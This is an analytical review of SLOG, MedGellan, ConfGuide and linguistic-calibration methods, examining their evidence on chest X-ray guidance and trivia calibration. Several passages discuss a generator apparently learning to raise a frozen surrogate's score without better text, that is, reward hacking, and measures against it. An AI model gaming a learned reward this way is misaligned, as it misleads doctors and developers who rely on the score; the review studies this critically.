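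The first part, the caption term, measures how badly the generator γ predicts the words of real reports. The second part is the average score of the descriptions γ generates for a set of images, D_tune. These images need no reports or ratings. In each round, SLOG draws a random batch of them, generates and scores descriptions, and adjusts the generator using equal numbers of captioned and scored examples.

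Suppose a change to the generator worsens the caption term by 0.02 and raises the average score by 0.05. With λ = 1, the total loss falls by 0.03, so training encourages the change. With λ = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.0195, so training discourages it. Banerjee and colleagues settled on values of 0.01, 1 and 10 in different experiments, a thousandfold range.

SLOG follows the gradient of the score directly, so it needs no reinforcement learning. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so the signal presumably reaches the generator through the embedding z. If so, the generator can raise its score by writing better descriptions. It can also do so by representing much the same description with different numbers that the surrogate scores higher, which doesn't help the reader.

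The workshop version offered some protection against this. Banerjee and colleagues noted there that fine-tuning changes the embeddings, and they proposed collecting new ratings and fitting a new surrogate in every round. The later version keeps one frozen surrogate. This avoids the repeated rating and refitting, but the surrogate's input gradually comes to mean something different from what it meant when the surrogate was trained. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* that fine-tuning the generator can also make SLOG expensive to deploy.

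### A classifier in place of the doctor

Ideally, each rating would compare a doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. Banerjee and colleagues had no large set of doctors' diagnoses, so they trained a classifier called HumanProxy to supply them. It takes an X-ray and its description and marks each of the 14 conditions as present, absent or unclear. The researchers got its training labels by applying CheXpert, an automatic tool that extracts diagnoses from reports, to the impressions. To imitate a shortage of human feedback, they used labels for only 10% of the training data.

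They then obtained the ratings by checking HumanProxy's diagnoses against the same labels. A classifier looks unrealistically good on examples it has already seen, so they divided the data into parts and rated each part with a version of HumanProxy trained on the other parts. They did this for both real findings and generated descriptions so that the surrogate would have examples of each.

A high score therefore means that HumanProxy would probably agree with CheXpert's labels for the impression. This is a reasonable target for a first experiment, but HumanProxy is only a substitute for a doctor, and CheXpert's labels are only a substitute for the correct diagnosis. If HumanProxy fails on a phrase that every doctor understands, the surrogate learns to give that phrase a low score. The ratings also don't show when a sentence that HumanProxy handles easily would mislead doctors.

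The surrogate also shares HumanProxy's architecture, a recurrent network with attention, and learned from the same portion of the data. That probably makes HumanProxy's mistakes easier to predict than a doctor's would be. The experiments may therefore overstate how well a surrogate can learn from a small set of ratings by real people.

The workshop version used an even cruder substitute. Its method called for the decision-maker to rate how useful a description was, which is close to an approval reward, but in the experiment Banerjee and colleagues derived the ratings from the reports themselves. Each report's rating was the sum of 1 for every condition it described as present, −1 for every condition it described as absent, and 0 for every condition it omitted or left ambiguous. A report that lists many diseases therefore scores higher than one that correctly rules them all out, even though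 both are informative. A generator trained on these ratings would have been rewarded for over-reporting disease.

The workshop experiment tested only whether a surrogate could predict the ratings. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on 3,073 new examples was 0.1744. The paper describes this as well within the ratings' variance of 0.1701, but variance is in squared units, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. If 0.1701 is the variance, the surrogate explained about 82% of the variation in ratings, but if it is the standard deviation, the surrogate did slightly worse than predicting the average rating every time.

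### A test with simple shapes

The 2026 version begins with a much easier task than reading X-rays. It uses CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes that contain simple coloured objects. Six rules determine the correct decisions, and pattern matching extracts the decisions from the generated text. Banerjee and colleagues compared SLOG with a baseline fine-tuned on captions alone. SLOG raised the average score from 1.95 to 2.28. It also raised micro F1, which pools the counts for all labels before calculating F1, from 95.05% to 97.12%, closing about two fifths of the gap to 100%.

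This is decent evidence that training against a learned score can make text more accurate. The scenes are simple and the rules are known, so there is little doubt about which decisions are correct. But pattern matching is an easier test for the text than a human reader, who might lose patience with a long description, doubt a true statement, or look at the picture and form their own opinion.

### Three X-ray captioners

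For the X-rays, Banerjee and colleagues applied SLOG to three related captioners. They also considered LLaVA, a general-purpose vision-language model, but its micro F1 before SLOG training was only 13.66%, and they did not expect SLOG to make up for such a low score. The table compares SLOG with the same captioners after ordinary fine-tuning. The last column repeats the comparison using CheXbert, another automatic tool that extracts diagnoses from reports.

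| Captioner | Gain in score | Micro F1, fine-tuned | Micro F1, SLOG | Gain in F1 (points) | Gain in F1 with CheXbert (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 0.05 | 32.55% | 33.91% | 1.36 | 6.59 |
| R2GenCMN | 0.17 | 31.34% | 32.04% | 0.70 | 3.34 |
| R2GenMamba | 0.01 | 30.97% | 32.90% | 1.93 | 1.01 |

Both the score and F1 improved for every captioner, as SLOG's designers had hoped. In the main results, though, captioners with larger gains in score had smaller gains in F1. R2GenMamba gained the least in score and the most in F1, while R2GenCMN gained the most in score and the least in F1.

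This is only suggestive evidence against the score. With three captioners, the two rankings would be exactly opposite one time in six by chance. Each captioner also has its own surrogate, fitted to its own embeddings, and the three surrogates do not share a common scale. A rise of 0.01 on one might represent as much predicted improvement as a rise of 0.17 on another. The CLEVR scores exceed 1, so they cannot be average probabilities of a correct decision. Shu and colleagues could compare predicted with actual accuracy because their surrogate's output was a probability, but SLOG's published scores do not allow that comparison.

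Two earlier drafts of the SLOG paper show how much the score's scale can shift even for one captioner. Both report training R2Gen with λ = 10. In one draft, SLOG raised the score from 0.31 to 4.26 and micro F1 from 26.19% to 27.35%. In the other, it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.44 and micro F1 from 25.07% to 27.38%. The F1 gain in the second draft is twice that in the first, but the score gain is only about an eightieth as large.

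The order is different again in the CheXbert column, where R2GenMamba has the smallest gain on both measures and R2Gen has by far the largest gain in F1. Between them, the two columns offer some support both for and against the claim that score gains predict F1 gains.

### Where the diagnoses came from

Only one person, a lung specialist in a small test, made diagnoses from SLOG's descriptions. Banerjee and colleagues do not state what made the diagnoses in the main X-ray results. Judging by their figures, it was probably not HumanProxy, which stood in for the doctor during training.

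Precision and recall together reveal how many times each condition was marked present. For edema, the recall figures for R2GenCMN fit a test set with 311 positive cases. A recall of 9.32% is then 29 correct calls, and a precision of 48.33% means that those 29 came from 60 calls in total. The same calculation works for the separate CheXbert results:

| Condition and method | Original R2GenCMN | Fine-tuned | SLOG |
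|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, main results | 60 | 112 | 124 |
| Edema, CheXbert | 60 | 112 | 125 |
| Pleural effusion, main results | 175 | 205 | 225 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXbert | 178 | 206 | 225 |
| Pneumothorax, main results | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Pneumothorax, CheXbert | 18 | 10 | 14 |

CheXbert takes only text as input. HumanProxy also takes the X-ray, and it was trained to predict the impression, which may include conditions that the findings don't mention. Such close agreement between the two on how often each condition was present would therefore be surprising. It is much more likely that the main results also come from a text labeller, perhaps CheXpert, which had already supplied the correct answers.

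If that is right, micro F1 in these tests measures whether a description mentions the conditions that the radiologist's impression mentions. An advantage over testing with HumanProxy is that the surrogate was not trained to predict the labeller's verdicts on generated text, so the gains do not come merely from exploiting HumanProxy's quirks. But the test would then involve no decision, real or simulated. A doctor also sees the X-ray, and may spot an effusion that the description omits or reject one that it wrongly reports. More accurate text should help on average, but how much depends on what doctors already notice.

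A text labeller can also reward plainer wording. A doctor would read "blunting of the costophrenic angle" as a sign of fluid around the lung, but a labeller that searches for the words "pleural effusion" might miss it. If SLOG trained a generator to name conditions more often instead of describing their signs, F1 could rise without a trained reader learning anything more.

The reconstructed counts also raise a doubt about the baselines. For R2GenMamba trained with SLOG, the main results and the CheXbert results both imply 115 calls of edema. For the fine-tuned R2GenMamba baseline, the main results imply 56 and the CheXbert results 121. Pleural effusion follows the same pattern, with 355 and 359 calls for SLOG but 283 and 352 for the baseline. Two labellers that agree on one model's text should not differ this much on another's, so the two baselines were probably different training runs. The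 better one, in the CheXbert results, reports about as many effusions as SLOG does. Much of R2GenMamba's 1.93-point gain, the largest in the main results, may therefore come from a baseline run that happened to be weak. The X-ray results can't settle this, because they give one figure per model and no range over repeated runs.

### More positive calls, right and wrong

The test set has 2,503 positive labels across the 14 categories, and the published precision and recall imply the following totals:

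| Captioner | True positives, fine-tuned | True positives, SLOG | False positives, fine-tuned | False positives, SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 800 | 847 | 1,612 | 1,646 |
| R2GenCMN | 819 | 861 | 1,904 | 2,011 |
| R2GenMamba | 731 | 856 | 1,487 | 1,845 |

SLOG made more positive calls with every captioner. With R2GenMamba it made 483 more, of which 125 (about 26%) were right. That is below the baseline's precision of 33%, but F1 still rose, because an extra positive call raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 31%, that threshold is about 16%.

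Banerjee and colleagues describe SLOG as improving recall without affecting average precision. That is fair for R2Gen, whose micro precision rose slightly, and for R2GenCMN, where it fell by 0.1 points, but for R2GenMamba it fell by 1.27 points. Whether the added recall justifies a loss of precision depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which F1 does not take into account. In screening, a missed disease may be far worse than a false alarm. In a hospital where each false alarm leads to another scan, 358 more false alarms might be too many for 125 more true positives.

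The improvement was also concentrated in a few conditions. Of the 47 additional true positives with R2Gen, 44 were pleural effusions, but SLOG also produced about 45 more false positives for effusion. It found 15 fewer cases of "no finding". With R2GenCMN, the largest gain was in lung opacity, a broad label for any unusually light area on the X-ray, where true positives rose from 79 to 119. SLOG had the best F1 on six of the 14 categories with R2GenCMN, and the fine-tuned baseline had the best on five.

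SLOG did little for the rarest conditions. No version of any captioner correctly reported a fracture. With R2Gen, SLOG found one of the 153 cases of pneumonia, and the paper counts this as a recovery because the baselines had found none.

### Does the caption term prevent over-optimisation?

Banerjee and colleagues recognise that a generator could learn to get high scores from the surrogate with text unrelated to the X-ray. They argue that the caption term prevents this. As evidence, they report that BLEU scores, which measure how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with a real report, stayed about the same.

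The argument has some merit, because the caption term compares each prediction with a real report on the same image and so penalises false statements as well as clumsy ones. A KL penalty would only keep the generator close to its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. But the caption term treats a report as a sequence of words, and only a small part of those words determine the diagnosis. Descriptions in these experiments averaged about 48 words. Changing "no pleural effusion" to "small pleural effusion" reverses a diagnosis but alters only about one word in 48, so it can barely change the BLEU score.

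In the draft where the score reached 4.26, BLEU hardly changed even though the score rose far out of proportion to micro F1. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised R2Gen's score by 0.11 and its micro F1 by 0.84 points. SLOG then raised the score by a further 3.95, 36 times as much, but micro F1 by only 1.16 points. The scores come from the same column of one table, so a difference in scale between papers cannot explain the mismatch. Most likely, the generator learned to raise the surrogate's score in a way that had little effect on its text, which the route through the embeddings would allow. Decisions did not get worse, so this falls short of the decline seen in the 2022 OpenAI experiments, but the caption term had not kept the score a reliable measure of decision quality.

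Training on the score alone would directly test whether the caption term keeps F1 from falling as the score rises. None of the published experiments does this. The λ = 0 baseline removes the score term instead, so it tests only whether the score helps.

A second safeguard in the experiments may deserve much of the credit. Banerjee and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. F1 is the measure that SLOG is meant to improve, so this is an outside check on the surrogate. If a large λ had made the generator exploit the surrogate at the expense of its diagnoses, the researchers would have discarded that run and reported a better one. The results therefore show how SLOG performs when developers can measure diagnostic accuracy and use it to choose λ, which they could not do if they had only the surrogate's score.

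Choosing λ this way may also slightly favour SLOG. Training runs differ by chance, so the best of several will often beat a single baseline run even if the score doesn't help. Testing on separate data does not remove this advantage, because a lucky run still produces a better model. The comparison would be fair if the baseline were run as many times as SLOG and its best run chosen in the same way.

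The paper acknowledges that guidance may contain false statements and suggests reducing them with a larger set of unlabelled images, arguing that SLOG "directly maximizes factuality". This depends on the surrogate being right, because SLOG maximises the surrogate's score. More unlabelled images would train the generator further to raise that score, but they contain no new information about which descriptions are true. If the surrogate scores invented effusions too highly, a larger set could make them more common.

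### How many ratings SLOG needs

Ratings from real doctors would be expensive, so it matters how many are needed. Banerjee and colleagues retrained HumanProxy and the surrogate for R2GenCMN with 1% and 5% of the training examples instead of 10%. An earlier draft describes a split with 125,417 training reports, 1% of which is about 1,250.

| Share of training examples | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
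| None (fine-tuned baseline) | 31.34% | 19.12% |
| 1% | 31.89% | 19.72% |
| 5% | 32.06% | 20.12% |
| 10% | 32.04% | 20.25% |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 14 categories, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. With a tenth of the data, SLOG kept about four fifths of its gain in micro F1 and just over half of its gain in macro F1. The generator trained with 1% found 850 of the 2,503 positives, the other two each found 861, and the baseline found 819.

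The researchers take this to mean that a modest number of ratings is enough, and the result also fits the very slow growth with data that Aouad and colleagues predict. If it held for doctors, a hospital would need only 1,250 rated diagnoses, which it could collect in a reasonable time. But a doctor's diagnoses vary with experience, fatigue and the rest of the patient's record, while HumanProxy always gives the same answer to the same input, so learning to predict a doctor would probably take more examples.

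Reducing the data weakened HumanProxy as well as the surrogate, so the 1% version learned from fewer ratings based on a worse substitute for a doctor, yet its results were only slightly worse. SLOG may be robust to poor ratings, or part of the gain may depend little on what the ratings contain and come from the choice of λ or some general effect of adding a second term to the loss. Training a surrogate on ratings shuffled at random among the descriptions would separate these explanations. If the shuffled version also gained half a point of F1, that gain could not come from what the ratings contain.

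## The physician test of SLOG, and its successors

The lung specialist who tested SLOG identified more of the conditions present with its descriptions than with those from the fine-tuned captioner, but also raised many more false alarms and made fewer correct decisions overall. Banerjee and colleagues' next two systems, MedGellan and ConfGuide, do not train the generator.

### One specialist and 55 cases

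The specialist, who had three years of clinical experience, judged whether each of 14 conditions was present in each case. Half of the descriptions came from R2GenCMN trained with SLOG and half from the same captioner after ordinary fine-tuning. Both halves covered the same cases in shuffled order, and nothing revealed which model wrote each description. The paper gives the number of cases as both 55 and 50, but its counts add up to 55 for every condition under each model, or 770 decisions per model.

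Banerjee and colleagues write that the specialist received the reports but do not mention showing the X-rays. If the specialist had only the text, the test measured what a doctor concludes from a description, not how a doctor combines it with an image. The specialist also made no decisions without guidance, so the test cannot show whether either set of descriptions leads to better decisions than the X-ray alone.

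The researchers intended the sample to include at least one positive case of every condition, but according to their counts, two conditions had none, fracture had one and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had two. The results for single conditions are therefore very imprecise. For pneumothorax, the 95% interval for F1 runs from 0% to 100% with the fine-tuned captioner and from 0% to 66.7% with SLOG. Even for enlarged heart, which had ten positive cases, the interval is 8.7% to 51.9% with the captioner and 22.8% to 63.2% with SLOG. The two intervals overlap for every condition.

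### Higher F1, fewer correct decisions

The paper reports precision, recall and F1. The other figures below are sums of its counts for the 14 conditions.

| | Fine-tuned | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 36 | 46 |
| False positives | 108 | 143 |
| True negatives | 562 | 527 |
| False negatives | 64 | 54 |
| Correct decisions out of 770 | 598 (77.7%) | 573 (74.4%) |
| Precision | 25.00% | 24.34% |
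| Recall | 36.00% | 46.00% |
| Micro F1 | 29.51% | 31.83% |

With SLOG's guidance, the specialist answered "present" 45 more times and was right in ten of those. This raised F1, which does not take true negatives into account, but reduced the number of correct decisions by 25. That number fell for ten of the 14 conditions, including four for which F1 improved.

This matters because SLOG's surrogate learned to predict correct decisions, and a correct "absent" counted as much as a correct "present". SLOG raised R2GenCMN's average score, yet the specialist's accuracy, which the score was meant to estimate, fell. One possible reason is that the researchers chose λ by F1, which favours a generator that reports more disease. Another is that HumanProxy, whose decisions the surrogate learned from, received the X-ray as well as the text.

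The sample is too small to be sure of either change. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval about −1 to 7.5) and recall rose by 10 points (about −4 to 24). These intervals are rough because they treat the two sets of decisions as independent, although one person judged the same cases twice. In the automatic X-ray tests, SLOG also reduced the number of correct labels for two of the three captioners, by 65 for R2GenCMN and 233 for R2GenMamba, but increased it by 13 for R2Gen.

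Accuracy is no better a guide here, since only 100 of the 770 correct answers were "present". Always answering "absent" would be right 87.0% of the time, well above the specialist's accuracy with either set of descriptions, while always answering "present" would give an F1 of 23.0%, not far below the specialist's. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 performance measures and recommend neither accuracy nor F1 for judging a medical model, because neither properly accounts for the harm done by each kind of error.

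### What a missed condition costs

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that SLOG's errors come mainly from over-detection, which they say medicine often considers less risky than missing a real case. That is reasonable as a general rule, but the verdict on SLOG depends on how much less risky it is. SLOG's guidance led to 10 fewer misses and 35 more false alarms. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, SLOG comes out ahead when

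$$10r > 35, \quad\text{or}\quad r > 3.5$$

The next table gives the total cost of all errors in the test, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as r.

| r | Fine-tuned | SLOG | Always "absent" | Always "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 197 | 100 | 670 |
| 3.5 | 332 | 332 | 350 | 670 |
| 6 | 492 | 467 | 600 | 670 |
| 9 | 684 | 629 | 900 | 670 |
| 12 | 876 | 791 | 1,200 | 670 |

SLOG's errors do the least harm when r is between 3.5 and about 9.8. Above that, misses are so harmful that calling every condition present would be better. Below 3, calling every condition absent would be better, so the fine-tuned captioner is the best of the four only when r is between 3 and 3.5.

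The probability of disease at which a doctor would act implies a value of r. Van Calster and colleagues explain that someone who would treat a patient with a 10% chance of disease accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so r = 9. The break-even value of 3.5 corresponds to acting at a probability of about 22%. In their example, surgery for ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to r between 19 and 1.5. That range includes the break-even value, so doctors who differed as much about chest X-rays would also disagree about whether SLOG is beneficial.

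A single value of r is itself a simplification, because the errors differ so much between conditions:

| Condition | Change in misses with SLOG | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Support devices | −3 | −1 |
| Enlarged heart | −3 | +1 |
| Lung opacity | −3 | +5 |
| Edema | −2 | +4 |
| Consolidation | −2 | +3 |
| Pneumonia | −1 | +1 |
| Lung lesion | −1 | +10 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | +4 |
| Pleural effusion | +1 | +4 |
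| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | +1 | +6 |

For enlarged heart, SLOG's guidance is better unless a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss. For pneumothorax, effusion and atelectasis, it is worse however false alarms are weighed against misses. Some of these false alarms could harm patients. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study comparing AI findings on chest X-rays with radiologists' findings, notes that a false lung nodule can lead to a CT scan and needless radiation, and that a false pneumothorax can, at worst, lead to a chest tube. But a missed lung lesion may be an early cancer, and some doctors would accept ten false alarms to find one.

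The "no finding" category also complicates the count because it reverses the two kinds of error. Failing to mark a healthy patient as "no finding" is closer to a false alarm than to a miss. Without that category, SLOG's guidance led to 13 fewer misses and 37 more false alarms, and the break-even falls to 2.8. Support devices are also a special case. *CRIMSON* (2026), a method for grading machine-written radiology reports, weights each abnormality by clinical significance and treats a correctly placed device as needing no action. Excluding devices as well brings the break-even back up to 3.8.

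Some of the false alarms may have been real conditions, because the correct answers came from an automatic reading of each report's impression, and radiologists do not write down everything they see. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), radiologists re-read X-rays from another public collection and looked for three conditions. The original report had not mentioned an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one of them saw one. If 13 of SLOG's 35 additional false alarms were real conditions that the reports had left out, SLOG would also be slightly ahead on correct decisions. But only one of the 35 concerned an enlarged heart, and omission rates could be quite different for lung lesions, which accounted for more of the 35 than any other condition.

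### MedGellan: guidance by prompting

Four of SLOG's five developers then tried guidance without fine-tuning. In *MedGellan*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model, Llama 3 70B, to read a patient's notes from arrival at the emergency department and then the chest X-ray report. The model summarises the likely problems and labels them with high, moderate or low confidence, but is instructed not to give a final diagnosis. Because the method doesn't use a surrogate, it has no learned score to over-optimise.

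The summary is meant for a physician, but in the experiments four language models took the physician's place. They predicted the diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded at discharge for 1,366 admissions. The models received only the summary in the guided condition, and either the arrival notes alone or the notes and the X-ray report in the unguided ones.

Guidance raised F1 for every simulated physician. When predicting broad groups of diagnoses, Llama 3 70B had a micro F1 of 0.39 with the notes and report and 0.50 with the summary. Its recall rose from 0.27 to 0.40 while its precision fell from 0.72 to 0.65, a trade-off similar to the one in SLOG's physician test. The paper calls the loss of precision slight, but on narrower groups Gemma 2 27B's precision fell from 0.53 to 0.42.

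These results provide little evidence about doctors. The smallest simulated physician, Llama 3 8B, gained the most on the broad groups (0.24 to 0.48), perhaps because a much larger model had done the reading. In most comparisons, adding the X-ray report to the arrival notes lowered F1, but a competent doctor should not do worse with more relevant information. Part of the benefit may therefore come from doing a task that weak models struggle with but doctors can already do.

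### ConfGuide: arguments for and against

ConfGuide, which the same four researchers released in April 2026, gives the doctor fewer conditions to consider. An existing classifier estimates the probability of each of 14 conditions from the X-ray, and ConfGuide flags those with a probability of at least 1 − λ (this λ sets the cut-off and is unrelated to the weight in SLOG's loss). For each flagged condition, Google's MedGemma 27B then writes two or three sentences on why it might be present and two or three on why it might not. The doctor reads these arguments alongside the X-ray.

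The cut-off comes from a method called conformal risk control. Let L_i(λ) be the share of the conditions present in X-ray i that the classifier fails to flag. The method takes n X-rays with known answers and chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For new X-rays drawn from the same population, the expected share of missed conditions is then at most α. Banerjee and colleagues used 202 X-rays and set α to 0.45, so the system could miss nearly half of the conditions present, on average, and still meet the guarantee. A stricter setting missed about 9% but flagged an average of 11.6 of the 14 conditions, compared with 7.3 at 0.45, so it would hardly have shortened the list.

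The doctor cannot restore a condition that the classifier has ruled out. On the 500 test X-rays, the classifier removed about 487 of the 1,392 positive labels before any reader saw them, though nearly half of the removed labels were for support devices. Learning to guide was meant to leave every decision to the person, but here the classifier makes about half of them, always by marking a condition as absent.

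The experiments again simulated the doctors, this time with two small vision-language models that could see the X-ray. Each model judged the flagged conditions with and without the written arguments, the comparison SLOG's physician test lacked. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Simulated doctor | Arguments | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
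| GPT-4o-mini | No | 40.84% | 55.56% | 47.07% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 44.30% | 59.41% | 50.76% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 31.99% | 62.57% | 42.34% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 41.06% | 60.56% | 48.94% | 74.9% |

F1 and accuracy both rose, unlike in SLOG's physician test. About three quarters of the flagged conditions were absent, so good reasons to reject them could help a reader a lot. With the arguments, Qwen produced about 640 fewer false positives and about 28 fewer true positives. Its accuracy was still below the 80.1% it would have reached by always answering "absent".

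The arguments also led the simulated doctors to reject cases of real disease. The classifier flagged 63 of the 78 cases of edema, and GPT-4o-mini accepted all 63 without the arguments but 31 with them. The classifier also flagged eight of the nine cases of pneumothorax. Without the arguments, Qwen had accepted two of these, but both models rejected all eight after reading them.

Two clinicians have tried ConfGuide, making 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report that it helped the clinicians identify some conditions and failed to help with a minority of others, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that reliable conclusions need a much larger study. An accuracy near 50% measured on 30 decisions would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

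## Surrogate readers: training text so that forecasts based on it are calibrated

SLOG's surrogate predicts whether a reader will make the right decision. A text can also help by showing how far to trust it, so that a doctor who reads that a diagnosis is uncertain orders another test instead of starting treatment. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a generator to do this by optimising the probabilities that a reader gives to the possible answers after reading a paragraph. The probabilities improved both when a language model read the text and when people did. But the people had already seen the correct answers and were told to interpret the text literally, so the test is weak evidence of how much they would have trusted it.

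### What calibration measures

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often they come true. If a reader gives 80% to each of 50 answers, about 40 of those answers should be right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort forecasts into groups B_j of similar confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps:

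$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Suppose a reader is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 right, then 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.1.

A low calibration error does not make forecasts useful. Someone who is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but those forecasts don't help tell a right answer from a wrong one.

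Band and colleagues connect calibration to decisions through a 2021 theorem by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and "I don't know" carries a penalty of β. If a reader's confidence c is calibrated, the average penalty for answering is 1 − c, so the reader should answer when c is above 1 − β. The theorem implies that no other cut-off does better on average, and that the reader can work out the expected penalty in advance. This guarantee applies to different ways of using one text, and doesn't establish which of two texts leads to better decisions. For example, a reader who has to answer every question is better off with a text that is right 78% of the time and always sounds certain than with a perfectly calibrated one that is right 65% of the time.

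### A reward for honest probabilities

Let x be the question, z the paragraph and y the true answer, and let f(x,z)_y be the probability that the reader gives to y after reading z. The reward is its logarithm:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose the answer is either A or B, and A is right 70% of the time. If the reader gives A a probability f, the expected reward is 0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f), which peaks at f = 0.7. The table compares the logarithmic reward with a simpler one, the probability itself.

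| Probability the reader gives to A | Expected log reward | Expected reward without the log |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | −0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | −1.389 | 0.696 |

Without the logarithm, a generator would maximise its reward by making the reader certain of A. The logarithm prevents this by heavily penalising high confidence in A in the 30% of cases where A is wrong. It also favours forecasts that separate likely answers from unlikely ones over a constant "65%".

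A trivia question has one right answer, so the ideal forecast gives that answer a probability of 100%. A generator that doesn't know the answer cannot produce this forecast. The best it can do is convey the probabilities its knowledge supports.

The argument is about the reader's forecast, so it depends on the surrogate interpreting text as people do. Suppose the surrogate takes "probably" to mean 70% but people take it to mean 90%. The generator would learn to write "probably" for claims that are true 70% of the time, because the surrogate's forecasts would then get the best possible average score, −0.611. People's forecasts would score −0.765, worse than if they had given A and B a 50% chance each. Band and colleagues avoided much of this risk because their generator mostly states percentages. They leave vaguer expressions, which different groups of people may interpret differently, to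 future work.

### Two stages of training

The generator was Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. The questions came from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset. A language model first turned each question into a request of the form "Write a paragraph about...".

In the first stage, the generator learned to express doubt. For each of 10,000 questions, the original model wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude combined them into one summary that stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If seven of the eight paragraphs named the same band, the summary would name that band with high confidence. Band and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to write such summaries directly.

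The second stage, called decision-based reinforcement learning, raised the log reward on 40,000 further questions, using forecasts from a surrogate reader. The surrogate's training data came from 20,000 separate questions. The first-stage generator wrote a paragraph for each question, and Claude read it and gave probabilities for the possible answers. Claude was instructed to ignore what it already knew about the topic.

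The surrogate reader consists of two networks. One, with 3 billion parameters, extracts from the paragraph a list of every proposed answer to the question. The other, which started as a copy of the first-stage generator, gives each listed answer a probability. Any answer missing from the list gets a probability of zero, but the researchers set a minimum of 0.0001 when computing the reward because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

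Because the second network rates each answer separately, the probabilities may not add up to one. A paragraph that presented two rival answers as certain could then get the maximum reward whichever was right. Band and colleagues address this by subtracting λ|1 − Σf| from the reward, where Σf is the sum of the probabilities, and they prove that the reward remains strictly proper if λ is above 1. They set λ to 5, so giving 90% to each of two answers results in a reward of about −4.1, while an even split results in −0.69. They also added a constant to every reward, which they found reduced reward hacking, and a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the surrogate.

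This surrogate's task is easier than that of SLOG's surrogate. It only has to predict what a reader would conclude from a paragraph, not whether the paragraph is true, because the dataset supplies the correct answer. When a paragraph includes "I estimate a 75% chance it is 'Treasure Island'", predicting the reader's conclusion is close to copying the number. The surrogate can still predict wrongly when the wording is unfamiliar, since it was trained only on first-stage paragraphs.

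The reward also covers only one question per paragraph, so it does not penalise the generator for a false statement about something else or for a needless "I am certain that...".

Band and colleagues used both the surrogate and Claude to choose which version of the generator to keep. They saved the generator every 20 steps of a 1,500-step run and picked the five versions with the highest surrogate reward on held-out questions. From those five, they kept the version with the lowest calibration error when Claude read its paragraphs. This check could catch cases where the surrogate misinterpreted a text that Claude interpreted correctly, but not cases where people would disagree with Claude.

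### Results with Claude and with people

The main baseline was the same Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without confidence statements. Its reward came from a learned model that predicted whether a paragraph contained the right answer. The table compares this factuality baseline with the calibrated generator after one training stage and after both. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

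| Test | Reader | Factuality baseline | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 1,008 questions | People | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| TriviaQA, 11,313 questions | Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Jeopardy, 10,638 questions | Claude | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (school and college science), 13,679 questions | Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
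| BioASQ (biomedical research), 1,515 questions | Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies of 500 people, scored by claim | Claude | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The gap between the factuality baseline and the calibrated generator is partly built into the measure. A paragraph that expresses no doubt counts as 100% confident, so its calibration error is the share of wrong answers. People also read the baseline as fully confident, since their calibration error for it, 0.404, is almost exactly the share of answers they marked wrong. Still, such confidence could mislead a real reader. If saying "I don't know" loses 0.3, a reader who fully trusts the baseline answers every question and loses 0.40 on average, more than the 0.3 lost by never answering.

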